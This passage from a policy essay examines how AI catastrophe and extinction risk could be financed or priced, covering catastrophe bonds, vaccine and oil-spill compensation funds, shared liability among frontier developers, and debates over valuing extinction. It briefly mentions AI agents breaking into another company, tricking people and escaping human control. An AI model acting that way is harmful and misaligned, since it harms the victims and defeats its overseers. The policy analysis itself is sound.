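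Comparing bond prices across developers is more promising than inferring a probability from a single price. If developer A's bond paid 10 percent interest and developer B's paid 14 percent, with equivalent triggers and the same term, investors would probably consider B more dangerous, whatever markup they charged. This works only if each bond depends on its own developer's failures, because an industry-wide trigger would set off both bonds after the same event.

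The pandemic bond shows that a bond's price can be far from what its probability of loss implies. In early March 2020, six weeks before Class B paid out, some dealers correctly anticipated the loss and were marking Class B down to 5 cents on the dollar. They were also marking Class A down by 20 to 25 percent, although the most it could lose to a coronavirus was 16.67 percent. Investors who wanted to sell during a panic apparently had to accept less than the bonds' terms alone would justify.

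### Data, disputes and delay

A lack of data doesn't rule out a bond. According to Bloomberg's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose ‘Once Untouchable’ Status* (2025), investors bought more than $5bn of catastrophe bonds with some exposure to wildfires in 2025, a few years after the market had considered wildfires too difficult to model. But wildfires happen every year, which gives modellers a chance to correct their mistakes.

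Cyberattacks are a closer comparison because people cause them and one flaw can affect thousands of companies. In late 2023 the insurer AXIS sponsored a $75m bond covering its losses from a cyber catastrophe over two years. Carrier Management (2023) describes it as the first of its kind in the public debt markets and reports that strong demand allowed AXIS to lower the price. Still, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes to the cost of full collateral. AXIS also had little influence over whether such an attack would happen, whereas an AI developer largely controls the risk it would pass to investors.

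That control makes the choice of trigger harder. If A's bond paid it $100m whenever one of its models broke into another company, an incident that cost A $20m would leave it $80m better off. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have triggered such a payout, even though its known costs were modest. A trigger based on court awards would so far have paid nothing, because Hugging Face has not sued.

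Readers of Reti and Weil's article raised harder cases, in which an AI might control money held in a human's name, trick a person into helping it, or work with models from other developers. In a pandemic, the World Health Organization counts cases and deaths, but much of the evidence about an AI incident would be in the developer's own logs. One reader also objected that no courts or measurements would be left to trigger a payment after the worst catastrophes.

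A late payout would do less harm if an AI bond were meant to compensate victims rather than to stop an attack in progress. But the World Bank could extend the term of its bonds by at most 12 months while it waited for a result. A lawsuit over an AI disaster could take several years, and investors could not use their money until it ended.

### Losses that arrive during a crash

Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, so investors buy storm bonds partly to spread their risks. But the pandemic bonds lost money just as other investments were falling. One fund manager who had bought some told Alloway that his firm would probably have bought a new series that excluded Covid-19.

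The same problem would be worse for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that leading AI-related companies have produced about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched. A catastrophe large enough to trigger the bonds would probably also lower those companies' share prices, and investors would demand a higher spread for the risk of losing money on both the bonds and the shares.

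Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. But suppose an investor holds $100m of bonds and has shorted $300m of technology shares. If a catastrophe wipes out the bonds and the shares drop 40 percent, the investor loses $100m on the bonds but gains $120m on the shares, and so has no financial reason to want the developer to be safe. Unhedged investors would want safety, but after a disaster they would also have a reason to deny that the disaster met the bond's trigger.

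### Whether any AI bond exists

No developer appears to have issued an AI catastrophe bond by October 2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July, still treats such bonds as a possible way to cover AI disasters.

Investors have, however, begun to accept other risks that people create deliberately. Terrorism bonds already protect insurance pools in Britain and France. In July 2026 Artemis reported the first one to cover terrorism in the United States, a $67.5m bond for the insurer AXA XL. It pays a 6 percent spread and has an industry-loss trigger. The same $67.5m also covers hurricanes, so the spread is not a price for terrorism risk alone.

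## Compensation funds paid for by the industry

A compensation fund needs no investors, because the law makes every producer in an industry pay a levy into it, usually a set amount for each unit sold. Victims claim from the fund by showing that the product harmed them, without proving that anyone was careless. If one company was to blame, the fund can pay the victims first and then try to recover the money from that company. Governments have set up funds for vaccine injuries, which are hard to trace to anyone's mistake, and for oil spills, which can cost more than a shipowner has.

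### The American vaccine program

Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, partly to stabilise the vaccine market, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*. An injured person files a petition against the US health secretary, and a special master at the Court of Federal Claims decides it. Manufacturers finance the fund through a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the tax on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is $2.25. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American law, puts the fund's balance at about $4.6bn and its payments so far at more than $5bn.

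An injury table lists the vaccines, the injuries and the time within which each injury must appear. If a case fits the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless there is evidence of another cause, according to American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. Other petitioners must show that the vaccine caused their injury. According to Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, this is much easier than winning an ordinary lawsuit, which would also require proof that the manufacturer was at fault. Awards cover medical costs, lost wages and legal fees. The program also pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, according to HRSA (2025), the health agency that runs it.

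In exchange, manufacturers get protection from lawsuits. Claimants must go through the program before suing, and a manufacturer is generally immune from liability for the unavoidable side effects of a properly made and labelled vaccine. The government has a right to recover money for the fund from responsible parties, but the immunity leaves few manufacturers it can recover from.

The program has paid more than half of some kinds of claim. For DTaP, the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026) lists 346 decided petitions filed from 2006 to 2024. The program compensated 193 of them, mostly through settlements. Manufacturers distributed about 130 million doses in that time, so the program compensated about 1.5 claims per million doses.

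Payment is often slow because many cases take years. Petitioners may withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026 would raise the tax to $2.20 a dose and require the government to estimate the cost of clearing the backlog, according to PolicyRisk.

People injured by Covid-19 vaccines have done much worse, because the program does not cover those vaccines. Before it could, Congress would have to tax them and the health secretary would have to add them to the table. Until then, claims go to a separate program for emergency medical products. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), that program had received 14,760 claims by June 2026, decided 8,004 and found 149 eligible for compensation. A fund for AI accidents that covered only listed models or listed kinds of harm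 would have a similar gap whenever a developer released something new.

### Oil spills

Oil spill funds also collect money from a whole industry, but the spiller pays first. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has been funded mainly by a tax on oil, which Congress last set at 9 cents a barrel through 2025. Congress has let the tax lapse before, including from 1995 to 2006. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the owner or operator must pay for a spill regardless of fault, usually up to a limit. The fund pays for urgent clean-up and for valid claims that the spiller doesn't settle, then bills the spiller.

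The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico was far too large for this fund, which could pay at most $1bn for one incident. The law capped BP's liability at $75m for damages, plus the cost of the clean-up. BP agreed to waive the cap, and the spill eventually cost it more than $60bn. Most victims' compensation therefore depended on BP's wealth and the political pressure on it.

Two international funds based in London cover tanker spills in their member countries, which do not include the United States. The shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. The main fund then raises the total available to roughly $280m, and the supplementary fund raises it to about $1bn in countries that have also joined that fund. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea pay for both funds in proportion to the amount each receives,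 and the funds collect much of the money only after a spill.

When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172m was available for compensation. Spanish courts later put the damage at well over €1bn. The international oil spill fund did not yet know how large the claims would be, so it first paid each victim 15 percent of the assessed loss. Member countries created a supplementary fund soon afterwards.

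### What a flat levy leaves unpriced

The vaccine tax shows why a levy on output prices risk badly. DT, which leaves out the whooping cough component of DTaP, protects against two diseases and is taxed at $1.50 a dose. HRSA counts six compensated claims from about 795,000 doses of DT, or 7.5 per million. That rate is five times DTaP's, but the tax on DT is a third lower. Six cases are too few to show that DT is more dangerous, but the tax would be the same if it were. When the program began, Congress tried to match the tax to the risk by charging $4.56 for the older whooping cough combination and 6 cents for DT, but it replaced those rates with the flat tax in 1997.

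Suppose two AI developers each earn $50bn a year, and one creates 1 unit of risk while the other creates 10. Each would pay $500m under a levy of 1 percent of revenue. The more dangerous developer would save nothing by becoming as safe as its rival. Under the earlier risk charge of $3.2bn a unit, it would owe $32bn and its rival $3.2bn.

A fund could scale its levy to assessed risk. One method sets the total the fund needs, here $1bn a year, and divides it among developers according to their share of the risk. Another sets a rate per unit of risk and lets the fund's income vary.

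| Levy | Safer developer pays | More dangerous developer pays | What the more dangerous one saves by cutting 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of revenue | $500m | $500m | $0 |
| $1bn divided by share of risk | $91m | $909m | $9m |
| $91m per unit | $91m | $909m | $91m |

The two scaled levies charge the same amounts at first. If the levy raises a fixed total and the dangerous developer cuts 1 unit, its share only falls from ten elevenths to nine tenths, and the safer developer's bill rises to $100m although it has done nothing different. With a fixed rate per unit, the same cut saves the dangerous developer $91m, ten times as much, and leaves the safer developer's bill unchanged. That saving is still less than 3 percent of the $3.2bn charge. A levy that only has to raise enough for likely claims will usually be too low to price a catastrophe.

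Scaling the levy to risk would also require the assessors described earlier, with access to each company and some protection from its pressure. Past incidents are easier to measure than risk, and a fund could add a surcharge for each one. But, as with a risk charge, developers would have less reason to look for incidents or report them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends anonymous reporting so that companies can share what went wrong without fear of lawsuits. This would help everyone learn from accidents, but the fund could not use anonymous reports to raise a company's levy.

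### Making rivals cover the shortfall

An ordinary levy could not raise enough money for a catastrophe in advance. A 1% levy on the combined reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly $135bn a year, would raise $1.35bn a year. At that rate, a fund would take about 740 years to collect $1 trillion. Most of the money would have to be collected after the disaster, as it is from the operators of American nuclear plants.

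Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of the damage, the other frontier developers would jointly have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. He takes the idea from US state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay claims against an insurer that has failed.

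Suppose a developer worth $400bn causes $1 trillion of harm. It pays everything it has, and three other developers, D, E and F, whose risk scores are 1, 2 and 3, pay the remaining $600bn.

| Developer | Worth | Risk score | First share of the $600bn | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $900bn | 1 | $100bn | $133bn |
| E | $500bn | 2 | $200bn | $267bn |
| F | $200bn | 3 | $300bn | $200bn |

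F cannot pay its share, so in this example D and E cover the missing $100bn in proportion to their scores. The victims receive the full $1 trillion, and F goes bankrupt because of an accident at another company.

If the chance of this disaster is 0.1 percent a year, the expected harm is $1bn, of which the culprit would count only $400m as its own loss. The scheme shifts the other $600m from the victims to the other developers, which gives them a reason to care how the culprit behaves. Friedman expects them to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and perhaps form a mutual insurer that gives safer members better cover, as many large American law firms have done.

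He also expects developers to share alignment tools. A developer earns little by inventing such a tool, because others can easily copy it. Under shared liability, the inventor might have to pay for its rivals' accidents, so it gains when they copy the tool and have fewer of them.

The risk score is a weak part of the plan. Friedman suggests a formula with inputs such as compute, the number of parameters and revenue from AI products, all of which mostly measure size. A developer that improved its monitoring would owe as much as before unless the formula also included a rating of its safeguards. Friedman compares the formula to the way the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, sets its charges. But the deposit insurer can draw on examiners' ratings of each bank and the records of hundreds of bank failures, and AI regulators don't have anything similar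 yet.

### Whether rivals would keep watch

Each developer would like the others to pay for monitoring. Suppose a monitoring program costs $250m a year and would halve one developer's 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster. That developer would gain $200m from the program, and the other three, D, E and F, would gain $67m, $133m and $100m. Together they would gain $500m, but none would gain enough to pay for the program alone. The four might agree to share the cost, though each has a reason to understate how much it would benefit. A compulsory mutual, funded by regular contributions, would make it harder for any developer to leave the cost to the others.

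The incentive also shrinks quickly when the added danger is small. In the earlier example, a developer skipped a round of tests that would have avoided 20 units of risk because it expected to gain $100bn. If those units were chances of a $1 trillion disaster, they would add only $12m to the total that the developer's three rivals expect to pay. The rivals would have stronger reasons to object, chiefly that they might lose the race.

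They would also need to know what the developer was doing. Frontier companies guard the details of their training and safeguards from each other, so an independent body with access to all of them would probably have to do the monitoring. It would need some power to act on what it found, such as raising a member's contributions or reporting the member to a regulator.

Shared liability could make rivals less willing to expose an accident. Under ordinary liability law, E loses nothing if a court finds the culprit responsible for $1 trillion of harm, and it may gain customers. Under Friedman's plan, the same finding costs E $267bn. E's engineers would be among the few people able to explain what went wrong, but E would want the court to find a smaller loss or another cause. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring every member to disclose incidents and protecting employees who testify.

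Friedman thinks that genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive American antitrust law, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would be hard to draw narrowly. Sharing test results does little harm to competition, but an agreement to delay dangerous models for six months, which might be the most useful safety measure of all, is also an agreement among competitors to withhold products. Incumbents could use a safety standard to keep out a newcomer. A regulator could approve each agreement and forbid discussion of prices and customers, but that would somewhat slow a plan meant to reduce reliance on slow regulators.

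Spreading the cost of accidents could also make each developer less careful. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make other developers pay only after the culprit has spent everything it has. In the example, the culprit then faces the same $400m expected loss as before. But Friedman worries that this could bankrupt a company that may be close to a major safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its technology, so he also considers making the others pay sooner. If the culprit's payment stopped at $200bn, its expected loss would fall to $200m and it would gain half as much from each precaution. To make up for this, he would treat the other developers' payments as a loan that the culprit must repay.

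Friedman argues that any remaining carelessness could be useful, since rivals who fear it will watch each other more closely. That is true only if they can act on what they see. The plan also depends on courts finding the culprit liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

### When all the developers fail together

A guaranty association works when one insurer fails and the others stay financially sound. An AI catastrophe could weaken every member at once, as it could in a mutual insurer. The four companies in the example are worth $2 trillion together. If the disaster halved the value of each, the company responsible could pay $200bn of the $1 trillion in damages, and the others would owe the remaining $800bn, which is everything they would have left. If the values fell by 60 percent, the victims would be $200bn short. These calculations hold only if somebody would buy the companies at those prices.

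Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The combined value of the four companies before a disaster would cover only one eighth of that. In the largest disasters, the fund's members would therefore be as judgment-proof as a single developer, even if they pooled everything they had.

Developers could also limit in advance how much they could lose. A large technology company might move its AI research into a subsidiary with few assets, and a small newcomer might join with almost nothing to lose. To prevent this, the law would have to apply to parent companies and require members to keep some capital or insurance, which would again raise the question of how much coverage insurers can provide. Like a risk charge, the scheme would not apply to developers in countries that had not adopted it.

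### Funds proposed for AI

Most other recent proposals combine a fund with insurance or government money. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, then a risk pool run by the industry, and finally federal reinsurance. The plan would collect some money before an accident, so it would depend less than Friedman's on what the surviving firms could pay. However, taxpayers would cover the largest losses through the reinsurance.

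*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed fund, modelled on vaccine programs, that would pay without proof of fault. It would cover people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test new products under supervision and with temporary exemptions from some rules. The state approves these experiments, so it has a fair reason to help pay when they go wrong. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* is more doubtful about public money for AI harms in general, because vaccines protect everybody while AI companies mostly pursue commercial gain. With public funding, taxpayers would cover the losses while the companies kept the profits. This objection is weaker against a fund financed entirely by developers, but such a fund would need enough capital to pay claims.

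The vaccine programs also offer a model for harm that crosses borders. During the pandemic, international agencies set up schemes that could pay people in poor countries and conflict zones without proof of fault. Suing a foreign manufacturer from those places would have been nearly impossible. If an American company's AI shut down a hospital in such a country, people there would have much the same difficulty suing the company.

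The South African government's draft AI policy, published for comment in April 2026, proposes a national "AI Insurance Superfund" for victims of biased algorithms and AI errors, according to The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* (2026). It is modelled on the country's troubled Road Accident Fund, whose income comes mainly from a fuel levy. Reckless and careful drivers pay the same levy per litre, and an AI fund that copied this levy would likewise charge careless and careful developers the same rate.

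Some in the industry already accept a levy for other purposes. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has called for one on the revenue of every company that sells AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. The money would support European culture, not accident victims, but a safety levy could reach foreign developers in the same way.

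## Whether extinction risk can be priced at all

Compensation funds, lawsuits and insurance pay people after a disaster. No such scheme can compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Whether a government could charge developers for the risk in advance is a separate question, which critics of pricing often don't address.

### Why nobody can insure against extinction

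Insurance works best when an insurer covers many similar losses that happen independently. Suppose it insures a million houses worth $300,000 each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The insurer expects about 1,000 fires, costing $300m, and the actual number will rarely differ from that by more than 100. If there is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a single fire that burns down every house, the expected loss is still $300m a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and owe $300bn at once if the fire happens.

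| Usual condition | House fires | AI disaster with survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent losses | Yes | Partly, because many companies use the same models | No |
| Odds that someone can estimate | Yes, from records | Roughly, from tests and smaller incidents | Only by judgment |
| A limited loss | Yes | Only up to the policy limit | No |
| Somebody left to claim | Yes | Yes | No |
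| Somebody left to pay | Yes | Probably | No |

Insurers need losses to be independent and limited, and these conditions are already hard to meet in disasters that people survive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model, because too many customers would claim at once. It also warns that a catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown.

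In *An Austrian Critique of Using Carbon Taxes to Manage Climate Catastrophe Risk*, Sheehan (2024) argues mainly that insurers can cover only classes of similar events whose past frequency they can measure, so they can't cover any unprecedented global disaster. This requirement is too strict. Poorly known odds make cover expensive, but insurers still covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a long record of losses.

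Extinction is uninsurable because no one would be left to make a claim or pay it. Insurers would still be willing to sell policies against it, since they would never have to pay out. Competition would push the premium down to the cost of the paperwork, however dangerous the developer was, so a law requiring developers to buy such policies would give them no reason to be careful.

A charge paid in advance can work even though extinction would leave no one to pay or receive compensation. The developer pays each month for the risk it creates that month, and the charge serves its purpose if it changes what the developer does. Setting the charge still requires an estimate of the probability of extinction and a finite value for the loss.

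### Contracts that nobody could collect on

Some people hope that prediction markets could supply the odds of extinction. Traders on these markets buy contracts that pay if an event happens, and a contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Suppose one contract pays $1m next January if humanity is extinct by then, and another pays $1m if it isn't. If the chance of extinction were 20 percent and traders could collect either way, the contracts would sell for about $200,000 and $800,000, ignoring interest.

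A contract that pays $1m if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its holder at any probability, because nobody could spend the winnings. A contract that pays $1m if humanity survives pays out in every case where money is of any use, so traders would bid it up to the price of a safe bond paying $1m on the same day. The first price would be close to zero and the second close to $1m whether the chance of extinction was 20 percent or one in a million.

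Share prices are not a good measure of extinction risk either. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why people who expect AI to end the world don't act on that belief in the market. *Betting on AI risk* reports two common answers. Some say they did, and got rich by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Others say markets cannot price an event nobody can foresee. The first answer shows only that these buyers foresaw the growth of AI, since an Nvidia share is worth most if AI succeeds and the shareholder survives.

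One participant in an online discussion wanted to use a market to decide whether a developer should train a new AI, and ran into the same problem. He considered auctioning three training permits a year, but they would go to whoever expected to make the most money. He also considered creating 11 votes on each training run and requiring the developer to buy six in favour. That would discourage projects that look dangerous, but good forecasters would gain nothing over bad ones. He ended up with ordinary liability and insurance, where people bet on questions that will soon have answers. Such markets could help to price precursors such as break-ins by AI agents, but not the last step to extinction.

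### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can work if the pessimist gets the money at the start. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the danger from AI fanciful, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of it. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth then. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world.

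If Yudkowsky valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, he would break even when the $100 equalled his expected repayment:

100 = 200 × (1 − chance that AI ends the world)

The break-even chance is 50 percent. Most people prefer money sooner, however, and Yudkowsky might die, go broke or forget the bet in a world that survives. If *r* is the yearly rate at which he discounts future money and *d* is the chance that he doesn't repay although the world survives, the break-even chance becomes

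1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>13</sup> ÷ (2 × (1 − *d*))

| Yearly discount rate | Break-even chance if he is sure to repay | With a 20 percent chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 38% |
| 2% | 35% | 19% |
| 4% | 17% | None needed |

In the last case, somebody who saw no danger at all would still gain by taking the $100.

Ordinary loans make the bet even harder to interpret, because nobody would collect on a mortgage after extinction either. A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* noted that people can bet on the end of the world by borrowing and against it by lending. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a return of 5.5 percent a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could borrow at 2 percent above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, so he should prefer the loan no matter how likely he thinks extinction is. Caplan said that for him the bet was mainly about whether real interest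 rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

The break-even figures therefore apply only to people who cannot borrow more cheaply. One participant in the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, about a similar bet, could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10 percent interest and with some risk of losing the collateral. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes repeating his own bet on steeper terms. He paid $250 to receive $500, adjusted for inflation, in less than four years, a return of at least 19 percent a year.

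Yudkowsky also warned readers not to infer too much about his beliefs. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to help humanity.

Bets like these could at best identify people who think extinction is about as likely as not. A single risk unit would add $0.0001 to the fair repayment on a one-year loan of $100. Interest at 2 percent would add $2, which is 20,000 times as much.

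### Soares's "apocalypse insurance"

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares also wants developers to pay before any disaster happens. He argues that they should have to buy "apocalypse insurance", although there would be no insurer. A developer would immediately compensate every person whose life it puts at risk. Soares compares this to charging airlines a very small sum for the chance that a plane falls on somebody's house.

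At $10m a life, each person would receive $10 a year for each risk unit. Developer A, with 2 units, would owe each person $20 a year, and developer B, with 8 units, would owe $80. A developer that created a 1 percent risk would owe each person $100,000 a year. Because people would be selling their safety, the right measure is the least they would accept, and at high risks no sum may be enough.

Paying the public gives a developer the same reason to be careful as paying the treasury, but it sends the money to the people who bear the risk. Sheehan objects to carbon taxes partly because governments would hand out the revenue as a dividend and keep no reserve for disaster victims. That objection doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to draw on a reserve, but it does apply to disasters with survivors. Apocalypse insurance therefore could not replace compulsory liability cover or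 a compensation fund.

Soares admits he has not worked out a full scheme. Developers might pay partly with a share of their AI's future earnings, but if a rival would have built the same AI slightly later and more safely, much of that value is not theirs to promise. It is also unclear who would collect on behalf of future people. His premiums would rise with the value of everything humanity might ever achieve, so they could be far larger than $10 a unit. He doubts any existing institution could run the system and instead advocates a worldwide halt enforced by governments.

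### When the expected loss has no limit

If the loss from extinction were infinite, the charge would be infinite too. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows how ordinary assumptions can lead to an infinite loss, a result he calls the dismal theorem. Applying the theorem to AI is an inference, though the economist William Nordhaus, one of Weitzman's critics, mentions "robotic enslavement" among other disasters that might raise the same problem.

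The argument begins with the bell curve, on which extreme outcomes are very rare. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that a result more than three standard deviations above the average occurs 0.13 percent of the time. But a forecaster who has seen few disasters doesn't know how wide the curve is and has to average over many possible widths, and the wide curves make extreme outcomes much more likely. The averaged curve therefore has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. The tail matters less as data accumulates, but it stays fat with any finite amount of data.

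The other half of the argument is how much a loss hurts. An extra dollar matters more to poorer people, and in economists' usual formula its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the dismal theorem, as losses get larger, the harm grows faster than the probability of the loss shrinks.

An invented example shows how the expected loss can be infinite. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion, a 0.01 percent chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on forever. Each step adds $10bn to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the steps would add $10bn, $1bn, $0.1bn and so on, and the total would never exceed about $11bn.

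Taken literally, treating extinction as an infinite loss means that society should give up nearly everything it produces to reduce the risk even slightly. Yet a regulator could not use an infinite loss to justify even a ban on AI, because a ban might slightly raise the risk of extinction from another cause, such as a pandemic, and the expected loss would then be infinite with or without the ban.

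Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies with the example of an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's formula, humanity should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus thinks survival should have a very large but finite value. If that value were $13 quadrillion, the total income-adjusted value of the lives of everyone alive, deflecting the asteroid would be worthwhile only if the chance of a collision were above about 1 in 1,300.

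Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough. In his simplified version of the theorem, the expected loss is infinite only if people's aversion to risk exceeds a threshold set by the shape of the tail. He estimated that shape from the worst falls in output and consumption in modern economic history, including those in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The resulting threshold is between about 3.3 and 5.5, above the 2 that Weitzman uses as a plausible value for risk aversion. This is weak evidence about extinction because every country in the data had survivors and other countries to trade with.

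Another objection is that the theorem does not include policy choices. Even the very worst outcomes should not affect the choice between policies if nothing could prevent them. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that the theorem can be extended to policy choices when a policy reduces the danger but leaves a fat tail. He reviews three kinds of criticism and accepts only the one about how people value extreme losses.

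Pindyck (2010) develops that criticism in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. Near-zero consumption usually means death, so an extra dollar at that point should be worth a great deal but not an infinite amount. Weitzman himself had set a floor on consumption, based on how much society would pay for its survival. If survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is 1 percent of today's consumption; if it is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, the floor is 0.1 percent.

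The table applies several floors to two sets of climate probabilities from Pindyck. Both sets give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. The chance of more than 20°C is 0.0045 percent in the thin-tailed set and 1.7 percent in the fat-tailed one. The table's figures show what a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is worth now, where 1 is its value if no warming occurs.

| Floor on consumption | Thin tail | Fat tail |
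|---|---|---|
| 9% of today's | 13 | 13 |
| 1% | 13 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 298 |
| None | 13 | Infinite |

Pindyck argued that the fat tail hardly matters if the floor is high. If the floor is low, the answer is finite but depends heavily on where the floor is, a point Weitzman had already made in anticipation of anyone who removed the infinity by adding a limit. In a symposium with both critics, Weitzman (2011) said he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technicalities. Nordhaus, in the abstract of *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

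If survival has a finite value, the charge for extinction risk is that value times the probability of extinction, so people who disagree tenfold about the value will also disagree tenfold about the charge. Adding up individual preferences may not settle the disagreement. Millner shows that society's loss can be infinite even when each person's is finite, because a tiny minority who are extremely averse to risk can dominate the total.

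### Whether a fee can buy permission

The moral objection to a risk charge is that no fee, however accurate, can entitle a company to impose a chance of death on people who have not consented. Someone who offers a neighbour money to bear such a risk needs the neighbour's agreement, but a government collects a risk charge without asking each person to agree. Soares calls it a form of theft to take large risks with other people's lives without paying them enough to offset the danger. His remedy has a similar difficulty, because people who cannot refuse a trade have not really agreed to it. If everyone could refuse, any one of 8.2 billion people could stop all development.

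Defenders of a charge can reply that zero risk is impossible. Aircraft, power stations and laboratories all endanger people who never agreed to them, and a world without advanced AI would still face pandemics and nuclear war. This argument is reasonable for a risk of one in a million, but it is a poor defence of the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1 percent a month, which is 10,000 times larger. People can also change the rules after a plane crash, which would be impossible after extinction.

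A better reply is to derive the price from a cap that voters or their representatives have chosen. The $3.2bn charge in the example of A and B came from a budget of 10 units and the developers' costs. Voters or their representatives would permit the 10 units, and the price would only determine how much each developer cuts, so a developer could not claim that its money had bought the right to endanger anyone.

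Setting a cap doesn't quite avoid putting a value on lives, because a society that stops at 10 units has declined to pay $3.2bn for the next cut. The table shows the value that different caps would imply if voters were weighing lives against costs.

| Cap | Price per unit | Implied value of each American life | Implied value if everyone alive counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units | $1.6bn | $4.7m | $0.2m |
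| 10 units | $3.2bn | $9.4m | $0.4m |
| 2 units | $12.8bn | $38m | $1.6m |

Voters might instead treat the cap as a limit on the risk anyone may impose on them, and care little about what the last reduction in risk costs. Either way, they would set the figure themselves instead of leaving economists to infer it from the wages of people in dangerous jobs.

Who gets to vote on the cap matters more. If the United States set it alone, about 4 percent of the people at risk would decide for the rest. An international agreement would represent more of them, but children and future generations would still have no say. Later voters can usually reverse a democratic decision that turns out badly, but they could not reverse extinction. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority and to include a cap of zero among the options.

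The government must also keep to the cap. In the earlier example, a fixed charge of $3.2bn left 15 units of risk instead of 10 when costs turned out higher than expected. A government that relies on the voters' permission would therefore need permits or a hard ceiling as well as a price. Even those would hold only the estimated risk to 10 units. If the assessors' estimates were a thousand times too low, the actual risk would be 10,000 units, far more than voters had approved.
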